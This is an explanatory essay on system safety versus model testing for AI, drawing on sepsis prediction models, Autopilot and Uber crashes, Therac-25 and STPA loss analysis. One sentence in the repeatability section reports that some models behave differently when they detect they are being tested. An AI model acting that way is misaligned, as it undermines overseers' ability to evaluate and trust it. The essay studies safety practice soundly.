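Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, restate the thesis with evidence from older disasters. AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model ranks the cases it should flag above those it should not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that shifted attention in road safety from careless drivers to the design of cars. Kroll and colleagues hold that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well it performs, and that better performance can make it more dangerous, as when more accurate recognition of people makes a surveillance system more effective.

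A good record in one system does not carry over to another. When Boeing wanted to add a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Similarly, a language model's success in an office assistant may not be sufficient evidence that it is safe to use in a clinic.

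Kroll and colleagues value model testing more than Leveson's first lesson might suggest. They say good results on tests of fairness, robustness and similar properties are necessary for responsible design, but not enough to establish safety. This is consistent with the weather example, because a system that was not designed responsibly can still be safe through luck or its operators' efforts.

Dobbe's 2025 paper responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, a review of general-purpose AI by 96 experts published that January. General-purpose AI means models, such as large language models, that can do many different tasks. Dobbe criticises two entries in the report's glossary. The first defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user. The second defines safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs,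 which makes safety a matter of what the model produces. He concludes that the experts confused safety with the reliability of models. He credits them with naming system safety as an approach, but regrets that they left it out of the executive summary.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), goes further towards his position. It describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in use. It cites a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same as more reliable models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The researchers measured those errors, so a better test could catch them. The study is therefore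 stronger evidence against the usual benchmarks than against testing in general.

Bengio and colleagues also list "system safety analysis" among their methods for analysing risk, and name STPA as an example. It is one of 14 entries in a table, and the discussion that follows covers benchmarks, model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The endorsement is also not quite independent, because Shalaleh Rismani, the lead author of the sepsis analysis, was one of the Report's core writers and Dobbe was an informal reviewer.

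### The case for working on the model

Some harms do come from a bad model, and a better model reduces them. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the cost algorithm, mainly by changing the model to predict medical need more directly. Training clinics to second-guess the old scores would have been a poor substitute.

Dobbe's supporters can reply that the evidence of the model's fault lay outside the model. To find the fault, someone had to ask what the programme was for and compare the scores with how ill the patients were. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers had worried about bias and still missed it, because they did not see what their choice of cost would hide. Once someone has asked the question, though, developers can run the comparison as another test on every new version. Hazard analysis and model testing are closer here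 than the debate suggests, because testers can use the analysis to decide what to measure.

The system view is harder to apply to general-purpose models because there is no single context to analyse. An analyst can draw a control structure for one sepsis alarm in one hospital, but one language model may help with both homework and legal contracts. Bengio and colleagues report that this variety of uses also makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every kind of failure, but a developer can at least start testing before knowing who the customers will be.

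Dobbe argues that if safety depends on context, nobody can claim that a model without a context is safe, so he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse. His position is consistent, but it gives little guidance to a company that has already built a general-purpose model and must decide what to fix before releasing it.

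A more practical answer is to divide the work, though this may leave some dangers unchecked. The developer could test for dangers that arise in almost any use, and each organisation that deploys the model could analyse its own system. But Dobbe, following Leveson, warns that outsourcing puts distance between the people who write software and the people who know where it will run. A hospital may assume that the developer has checked something that the developer assumes is the hospital's job.

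Low cost and repeatability are other reasons to test models. A developer can run a benchmark on each new version, compare the score with last month's and publish the test for others to repeat, whereas the results of a hazard analysis depend partly on who takes part. But repeatability is mainly an advantage of benchmarks. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, and models can sometimes get the right answer on a multiple-choice benchmark by a shortcut. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Repeating a test that measures the wrong thing will also reproduce its misleading result.

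The same doubts apply to hazard analysis. Kroll and colleagues list as an open question whether STAMP will also be useful for AI systems. They also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people will mistake a system that passes it for a safe one.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim that work on the model is not sufficient on its own is easily confused with the strong claim that such work cannot secure safety, however good it becomes. Dobbe defended the weak claim in 2022, using the word "alone" in his central statement. His 2025 statement that AI models cannot be safe in isolation is closer to the strong claim.

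The cases strongly support the weak claim that accuracy does not guarantee safety. One system in which an accurate model causes harm is enough to show this, and there are several.

The strong claim does not follow from the idea that safety is emergent. A car's stopping distance depends on its brakes, its tyres, the road and the driver, but if worn brake pads are the only thing wrong, new pads will fix it. Similarly, a change to a model could remove a hazard if every path to that hazard runs through the model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data prevented models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. A model without that knowledge can't pass it on in any context, at least until someone trains it further. But somebody had to identify the hazard before the developers knew what to filter out.

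A narrower version of the strong claim that does hold up is that testing a model alone can't show that the system is safe. New brake pads may make a car safe, but testing the pads on a workbench can't show that, because the tyres may be bald. Likewise, the right change to a model may be all that a system needs, but somebody has to look at the rest of the system to know that.

### The dispute over probabilities

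Dobbe also objects to how probabilities enter the design of learned components. Training makes a desirable output more likely but does not guarantee it, and it combines many different dangers into a single number without requiring anyone to list them. Suppose one sepsis model misses 1 per cent of cases at random, and another misses 1 per cent because it fails on every infant below a certain weight. Their scores are the same, but a hospital that knew about the second model's errors could guard against them.

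Kroll and colleagues criticise a common calculation in which an organisation multiplies the failure probabilities of separate components, gets a very small number and stops worrying. Each probability is also an estimate, which may have come from the component's manufacturer.

Take a model whose answers a human reviewer checks. The probability that an error gets through is:

P(error gets through) = P(model errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the model has erred)

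If the model errs in one case in 100 and the reviewer misses one error in ten, an error goes uncaught in one case in 1,000, assuming the two failures are independent. But the reviewer may come to trust a model that is nearly always right. The table uses invented figures to show the effect if she begins to miss eight errors in ten.

| Model errs | Reviewer misses | Errors that get through in 1,000 cases |
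|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 in 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 200 | 8 in 10 | 4 |

In the last row, the developers have halved the model's error rate. If that improvement made the reviewer stop checking carefully, the system now lets through four times as many errors as it did with the worse model.

Probability theory handles all three rows correctly. But the reviewer's performance in a short trial, when she is alert and expects errors, may not hold after months of routine work. Automated safeguards can have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as several layers of independent safeguards, but they also report that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. If two filters have the same weakness, the second adds little protection.

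Risk analysts can object that a method without likelihoods gives no way to rank hazards. The sepsis analysis found twelve unsafe control actions in clinical use alone, and a hospital cannot put the same effort into each. A risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and impact, would at least rank them. Severity alone is a poor guide, because almost any of the twelve could conceivably lead to an infant's death.

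Defenders of the system-theoretic approach reply that a ranking based on guesses may be worse than none. Suppose another, equally severe hazard occurs 3 times in 1,000 cases. It ranks above the reviewer problem only if the reviewer stays alert, and nobody knows before the system is in use whether she will. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson holds that the probability is unknowable. Defenders of the approach prefer to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise, which makes its likelihood irrelevant.

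Redesign is better where possible, but often it is not possible. The hospital has to weigh untreated sepsis against unnecessary antibiotics, so it needs to know how often each occurs. Rejecting probabilities completely would also have ruled out the calculation that revealed the danger of alarm fatigue.

The objection to probabilities still applies where there is no data to estimate them from. The hospital can count sepsis cases and false alarms before launch, but it has no data on how often a tired clinician will dismiss a true alarm six months later. Until it has that data, a written scenario and a plan to record how staff respond will be more useful than an estimate.

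## How does the context of use create hazards?

The same model can be safe in one setting and hazardous in another. A new setting can change the data the model receives, what people believe about the model, and the work they use its output for. Accident investigators and medical researchers have documented cases of each.

### A setting that differs from the training data

Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Like the planned alarm for preterm infants, the model estimates risk from routine records. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own studies at three sites.

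Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of their 38,455 hospital stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also picked up just 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed.

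Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Like the extra temperature readings in the preterm example, antibiotics appear in the records only once a clinician suspects an infection.

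*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs at other hospitals, from 0.47 (slightly worse than random guessing) to 0.83. In the meta-analysis, the pooled AUC was 0.65 and the heterogeneity index was 99.7 per cent, which means chance explains almost none of the variation. The model used the same fixed weights everywhere, so the variation must have come from the hospitals and differences in how researchers tested it.

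Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the first version at every site, but its performance still varied between sites.

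| Health system | AUC | Threshold that detects 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would have received fewer alerts but missed more than 40 per cent of cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections patients already have when admitted than on those that begin in hospital, which are harder to predict. The model's reliability also depends on laboratory results. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so the model could not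 reliably warn staff about them.

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames the Michigan result on the hospital's records. He writes that staff entered laboratory values and vital signs late, or in fields the model could not read, and that a clinician working from the same records would have had the same trouble. The 2026 validation suggests that records were not the whole cause, because the second version did better at every hospital when both versions scored the same patients from the same records. But local tuning may have helped the second version handle each hospital's record-keeping, so poor records could still be part of the cause. Unlike the model, clinicians can also examine the patient.

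### A wrong mental model

Designers' and operators' mental models of a system tend to diverge. Dobbe explains that operators often have sensible reasons to depart from the designers' procedures, such as time pressure or first-hand experience that the designers lack.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer as the truck crossed a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which controlled the car's speed and kept it in its lane but required him to watch the road. In its first statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

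The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify traffic crossing the car's path. The US road safety regulator found no defect in the Tesla, and none of the carmakers it contacted had designed their automatic braking to identify crossing traffic either. Autopilot could therefore work as designed and still drive into a trailer crossing its path.

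The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1 per cent. According to the owner's manual, drivers should keep their hands on the wheel at all times and use the steering feature only on highways with entry and exit ramps. Neither road he took was that kind of highway, but the car let him switch Autopilot on. A driver could easily conclude from this that the feature was suitable for the road.

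NTSB investigators concluded from this pattern of use that the driver relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits. They could not establish whether he knew of the manual's warnings or why he was not paying attention, so their account of his mental model is inferred from his behaviour.

The car's process model of the driver was also wrong. Autopilot measured his attention by the turning force of his hands on the wheel. On the final trip it displayed a warning seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but it never reached the second, louder chime because a touch on the wheel restarted the sequence. NTSB investigators pointed out that driving is mainly a visual task and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with their valve signal, which also measured something other than the state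 that mattered.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed the car driver to disengage for so long. Four months after the crash, Tesla shortened the time before the first warning and made the steering feature switch off for up to an hour after three ignored alerts. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which would turn an instruction in the manual into a constraint that the car enforces.

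### Work that changes how people use the output

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, shows how routine use can make a safety check ineffective. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, describes the case in an opinion piece for Military Times. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press "P" to proceed. Because the messages were common and rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. In one case, an operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Dickerson counts six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

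Suppose an operator sees 100 messages a day for 250 working days, and only one of those 25,000 messages accompanies a real overdose. Pressing "P" is the right response to the other 24,999. The operator's confirmation was meant to be a safeguard, but she had learned on the job to give it automatically. Careful operators would not have made the machine safe, because the software also had several dangerous flaws, but a clear and rare message would have given them a reason to stop.

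In Tempe, Arizona, the work changed because Uber reorganised it. Its Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in modified Volvo cars, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the collision.

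| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking |
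| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it sometimes predicted that she would stay still and sometimes that she would travel along the next lane. The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing that way.

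Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second the operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over, but the car gave her no signal. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

Other decisions made safety depend even more on the operator. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests to avoid possible interference between radars. Simulations by Volvo suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The second operator used to take notes on the system. A new tablet made that task simple enough for the driver to do alone, but it sometimes required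 looking away from the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

Each change had a practical reason, but together they left one person as the main protection against the software's mistakes. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

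### Human oversight as a safeguard

According to Leveson, operator error is a product of the operator's environment, but Dobbe points out that this lesson is hard to accept in hindsight. People who know how an accident ended tend to look for what the operator did wrong and overlook why the action seemed normal at the time.

The NTSB's findings on Tempe partly support Leveson. They describe the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to set in when an automatic system seldom fails. Earlier studies had found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The report calls humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If that is right, Uber's plan relied on people for a task that decades of research had shown they do badly.

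Leveson's view is compatible with holding the operator responsible for choosing to stream a show despite a company ban on using phones, but it concerns what would prevent the next crash. A replacement would have had as little to do in the same car, and almost no chance of a supervisor checking the video. Stricter rules are the usual response, but Uber already had a rule, and Dobbe reports that checklists and stricter procedures have proved insufficient and can even make matters worse. He also cites a warning that human oversight can become a rubber stamp for harmful uses of AI, with front-line staff blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

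Leveson gives three principles for designing systems that people and machines control together: redundant paths, incremental control and error tolerance. The changes Uber made before it resumed testing in December 2018 show what these principles can mean in practice.

With redundant paths, no single error can stop the operator from keeping the system safe. Uber, for example, left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and put a second operator back in the car.

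Incremental control gives the operator enough time and feedback to act, in small steps where possible. Uber gradually removed the silent delay in braking. Even an alert at the start of that delay would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds to act. A warning triggered when the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead could have come about four seconds sooner, but it might have sounded so often that operators learned to ignore it, as Therac-25 operators did with that machine's warnings.

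Error tolerance lets operators see a reversible mistake in time to correct it. For example, Uber installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. The operator can correct this mistake if the alert comes before a pedestrian appears. A dose of radiation can't be reversed, so a machine like the Therac-25 has to stop the error before the beam comes on.

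According to the NTSB, the second operator and the new cameras only began to address Uber's weak oversight. The simulations and track tests that support the company's changes covered the software and the brakes, so they do not show how well the new arrangements kept operators attentive.

### When do people catch the errors?

Dickerson argues in Military Times that it is a design failure to give a person no function except approving a machine's actions, because the person's attention and skills decline. Clinicians on a hospital ward are in a different position because they have their own reasons to watch the patient, and the 2026 validation of Epic's model contains some evidence that they catch what a model misses.

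At the threshold the researchers used, the model gave no warning before the onset of sepsis in 40 per cent of the 7,401 visits with the disease, or about 3,000 visits. Clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics in all of these visits by definition, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had done both. A case that both the model and the staff missed would therefore not appear in the figures. The study shows that clinicians caught many of the model's misses, but not what share they caught or whether they caught them in time.

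False alarms are hard to study for a related reason. Suppose the model flags a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than infection. If the clinician trusts the alert and orders a culture and antibiotics, the patient may meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the study will count the false alarm as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that changes in clinicians' behaviour could have inflated the model's accuracy, though the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals switched versions. A more direct test would have physicians review the records without seeing the alerts, and then count how often staff had followed false alerts.

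The clinicians' advantage was that they examined patients and ordered tests whether or not the model had raised an alert. The model could also help them, because when it was right, its first warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. The study did not examine whether the earlier warnings saved lives.

The operator in Tempe could also have seen the danger for herself, since the street was lit and nothing blocked her line of sight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. But the only task that required the operator to keep looking at the road was supervising a system that usually drove without her help.

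A hospital can preserve the clinicians' advantage by continuing its normal examinations after it installs an alarm. Wong and colleagues also recommend team meetings or bedside checks by nurses to separate true alerts from false ones. These checks take time, since staff in their study would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be false.

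## Whose losses count, and who decides?

Everything in an STPA traces back to the losses listed in step 1, so the analyst will not look for hazards that lead to an unlisted loss or write constraints to prevent it. For the sepsis alarm this caused little trouble, because everyone agrees that the death of an infant is a loss. Stakeholders in many other machine-learning systems disagree about what counts as harm.

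Rismani and colleagues note that analysts have traditionally applied STPA where people agree on what is unsafe. A plane crash, for example, is bad for the passengers, crew, airline and manufacturer alike, and nobody disputes that it happened. The harms of AI systems are more varied and contested, and often depend on context. A benefits office that uses a model to detect fraud may rank fraudulent payments as the most important loss, while a family it wrongly accuses, as Dutch authorities accused many families, would rank false accusations first. STPA's definition of a loss covers both, but it does not specify which stakeholders the analyst should ask.

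### Three categories of loss

Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three categories. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones: death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses occur when a system works less well than people expect, or when someone loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are other harms to people and groups, such as loss of privacy or justice.

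Besides the sepsis alarm, they analysed two other systems. One is an experimental program that learns by trial and reward how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give a patient with diabetes. The other is a text-to-image model that a filmmaker uses to turn written prompts into a storyboard for a client.

| Category | Insulin dosing | Storyboarding |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Life or injury | None |
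| Performance-related | Efficiency, money | Efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Sociotechnical | Quality of life, including comfort and autonomy | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

The categories prompt analysts to look beyond injury, but an entry such as "loss of money" doesn't specify whose money. Rismani and colleagues record that patients want to keep the cost of their care down and physicians want to maximise their income. If the device saved patients a paid appointment, their physician would lose the fee.

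The conflict is sharper in storyboarding, between the company's reputation and the artist's creativity. The company filters prompts and images to block harmful content, and its product team may also restrict what the model can draw, often for legal or reputational reasons. As an invented example, suppose artists send 10,000 prompts, 100 of which would produce a harmful image, and the company can choose between two filter settings.

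| Setting | Harmful prompts that get through | Legitimate prompts that the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Loose | 20 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |

The strict setting stops 15 more harmful images and blocks 891 more legitimate prompts, or about 59 for each extra harmful image it stops. A company worried about its reputation would probably choose it, but many artists would not. The right choice depends on what the harmful images show and who would suffer from them, so it is not a purely technical question.

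### Drug risk scores and police photographs

In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues set out to extend STPA to social and ethical risks and to develop design changes to control them. Jatho and most of the same colleagues published two case studies in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023).

One case concerns prescription drugs. Every US state has a programme to monitor prescriptions and curb addiction and overdoses. In most states, doctors and pharmacists must check a score, which a machine-learning model calculates, for each patient's risk of misusing drugs. Jatho and colleagues first wrote down more than 30 possible losses and then reduced them to five types:

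- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- disparity of benefit or harm between groups
- social or economic injury, such as damage to a patient's job or privacy
- damage to the quality of health care, such as doctors abandoning patients
- coerced criminality or unsafe treatment, including more scrutiny from the police

They found that the programmes were meant to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the model was designed to minimise drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. As states adopted the programmes, diversion and opioid prescribing fell, but the overdose death rate rose. These trends do not prove that the programmes caused deaths, but the analysis suggests how they could. Patients' scores also affect their doctor's rating, so a doctor may turn away a patient in pain to protect it. The patient may then buy drugs illegally.

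This finding depends on the list of five types of loss, which includes police scrutiny but not diversion. A drug enforcement agency might have listed diversion first and seen police scrutiny as part of the programme's purpose. An analyst using that list could have concluded that the model had the right target. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already identified the mismatch. They say it came up in the first steps of STPA, but they had drawn on research about these scores, so the case does not show that they would have found the mismatch without it.

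They also cite research by the economist A. E. Kilby on models that use similar data. Only 11 per cent of the patients with the highest 1 per cent of scores needed the intervention, and these patients made up 37 per cent of everyone who needed it. In a population of 100,000, 890 of the 1,000 highest scorers would not need the intervention, while about 187 patients with lower scores would.

The second case is police facial recognition, in which a model compares a photograph of a suspect with a database of faces. The analysts separated four losses to society from five losses to individuals, because some harms can only be described for society as a whole. A wrongly arrested person may lose a job or a university place. Society may lose justice, public resources, or opportunities for a whole group, and it may lose privacy if people live under surveillance or believe that they do.

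Jatho and colleagues treated the development team as a controller and focused on its decisions. The team's failure to define measures of success that account for social and ethical effects is an unsafe control action. An investigator may then trust a match too much, a witness may wrongly confirm it, and the police may arrest someone who merely looks like the suspect. Even a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would misidentify about 5,400 people if the police used it on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults.

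One hazard on the list is that the actual perpetrator is not in the database. Inverting it gives the constraint that the database must contain the perpetrator. Nobody knows in advance who will commit a crime, so the only sure way to satisfy this constraint is to include everyone, which would cause the loss of privacy. The analysis helps expose the conflict between this constraint and privacy, but somebody still has to decide how many innocent people's photographs the police may keep.

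### Ways to build the list

The drug score team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. Four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert did the facial recognition analysis. Neither team had access to the real systems, so they worked from manuals, patents, testimony and similar documents. They also had no one to represent patients or people the police had wrongly arrested. Jatho and colleagues warn that an STPA depends on its team's expertise much more than a conventional safety analysis does.

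To make up for what a team does not know, analysts can start from a harm taxonomy, a classified list of harms that researchers have already documented. Jatho and colleagues used one by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which has five categories:

- Allocative harm: a system distributes benefits unfairly, for example by making treatment harder to get for some groups.
- Representational harm: it reinforces a demeaning picture of a group, for example as people who seek drugs.
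- Quality-of-service harm: it works worse for some people or costs them more effort, such as intrusive questions at the pharmacy.
- Interpersonal harm: it damages relations between people, as when someone creates sexual images of a person without consent.
- Social system harm: it damages society more widely, for example by spreading misinformation.

A taxonomy helps analysts remember what to look for, but it can't show which harms matter most to the people in a particular case. Rismani and colleagues draw on value-sensitive design, an approach to technology that starts with those people. The analyst works out what each stakeholder values, as in step 1 of the sepsis example, but also records where those values conflict. For the insulin program, Rismani and colleagues identified ten kinds of stakeholder, including the patient, the sensor manufacturer and the provincial government that might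 subsidise the device. But they developed the analysis with two machine-learning researchers and report no interviews with patients, so the values they list for patients are largely other people's account of them.

The more direct method is to ask stakeholders what they value. To study the storyboarding case for *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage text-to-image models. The artists spoke of creativity, efficiency, their reputations, and access to the medium for a diverse group of artists. The interviewees wanted appropriate, good-quality images and also cared about diversity and their company's reputation. The researchers turned these values into the six losses in the table.

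The researchers consulted participants but conducted the analysis themselves, and they acknowledge that the participants did not fully take part in it. They also mention that artists worry about their livelihoods and about companies using their work as training data, but the six losses include neither loss of income nor loss of control over one's own work. This may be partly because the researchers invited only artists who had already used text-to-image models and excluded image collection from the scope of the data analysis.

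### From values to constraints

One objection to the extension is that an engineer can't enforce a contested value. Anyone can check whether a train is moving with its doors open, but there is no such test for "the system must preserve diversity". Two people could look at the same thousand images and disagree about whether the system had met that requirement.

The objection is right about the loss itself, but an analyst writes constraints on hazards and control actions, which are more specific. In the storyboarding case, the loss of diversity leads to the hazard of a training dataset that lacks diverse representation. One way to cause this hazard is to design a bad language filter. Developers use the filter to remove text that is not in English, but it may also remove new English words and words that particular social groups use. The model would then handle prompts with those words badly,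 which could alienate artists from those groups. An illustrative constraint would be:

- The language filter must keep at least 95 per cent of the image captions that contain words from an agreed list of new and community-specific English words.

The product team can enforce this constraint, and anyone with the filter and the list can check it. People may still argue about the words and the percentage, but that argument is easier to settle than one about diversity in general. The constraint prevents only one way of losing diversity, since the model could process every listed word correctly and still produce stereotyped images. Jatho and colleagues also point to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A team might make sure the filter keeps the listed words but neglect all the others.

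Creativity is harder to protect. The company could limit the share of legitimate prompts that its filters block, but an artist who gets every image she asks for may still find that her work has started to look like everyone else's. No filter setting would prevent that, and it is not clear which controller could. The objection holds for this kind of loss, at least until someone finds a control action that causes it.

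A loss can also be on the list and still have no effect on the analysis. Rismani and colleagues give two hazards for the insulin device in operation, too large a dose and too small a dose, and link both to all four losses, including quality of life, which covers autonomy. If the device always gave the right dose but the patient could never overrule it, the patient would lose some autonomy without either hazard occurring. Adding the hazard "the patient cannot stop or change a dose" would lead to a constraint that an inspector could check by pressing a button. That constraint would also create a new conflict, because a patient could stop a dose that he needed.

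### How long can the list be?

The published cases suggest that the number of losses is not the main problem, although these cases are small. If harm to any value can count as a loss, the list could still grow until nobody can finish the analysis.

| System | Losses | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin device in operation | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Sepsis alarm in clinical use | 5 | 3 | 12 |
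| Prescription drug risk score | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Training data for text-to-image model | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Police facial recognition | 9 | 21 | 32 |

The amount of work seems to depend more on how many control actions the analysts examine, which was 16 in the facial recognition case and four in the insulin case. Analysts can limit that number by narrowing the scope, as Jatho and colleagues did when they analysed only two of the seven main control loops around the drug score.

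The guideline by Rismani and colleagues recommends four to six losses and no more than ten. This limit keeps the analysis manageable, but someone has to choose which losses to merge. In the drug score case, the long list included survivors of sexual assault, people with arrest records and poor patients as groups the score might treat unfairly. The short list groups them all under disparity of benefit or harm. A developer who saw only the short list might compare scores by race and sex and never think of survivors of assault. Jatho and colleagues published both lists, so readers can see what the short one leaves out.

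### Who has the power to write it?

Dobbe warns that formal modelling can entrench the power of those who commission it. Whoever pays for an analysis can usually choose the analysts, the system boundary and the people to consult. Once those choices are part of a diagram with numbered hazards, they can look like technical facts.

Some of the published examples support the warning. Rismani and colleagues illustrate their guideline with COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They list four losses, not necessarily in order of importance: Northpointe's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. The company and the judge each have their own entry, while a defendant's time in prison is at best part of "justice". In the facial recognition case, the development team sets the criteria for whether to launch the system. The people whose photographs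 are in the database might think the developers should not make this decision.

Dobbe also co-wrote the guideline, which offers a partial answer. Rismani and colleagues accept that no method can force an analyst to be thorough. But because the analyst must write down the losses at the start, other people can see what is missing and challenge the omission. In the storyboarding case, a reader who knows that artists worry about their income can quickly see that income is not on the list. The control diagrams can also help people notice and challenge omissions. The insulin diagram puts the patient at the bottom, with no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the learning program, and a reader could use this to start an argument about autonomy.

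Some people have more say than others over which losses count, whether or not analysts use STPA. According to Rismani and colleagues, company policies and informal conversations among a few invited people currently shape which harms developers try to prevent. They recommend having several analysts, chosen for their different backgrounds, work separately and then compare their results. This would help catch losses that a single analyst might miss, though less so if the same company chose all the analysts.

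People can challenge a list of losses only if they can see it. *Beyond the ML Model* notes that companies generally treat problems with their internal processes as confidential, so a company could complete a careful analysis and never show the losses to outsiders. Publishing the list would not by itself give an artist or a patient the authority to change it. For that, someone would have to show them the list before the system launched and have a duty to respond to their objections.

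## How do institutions enter the analysis?

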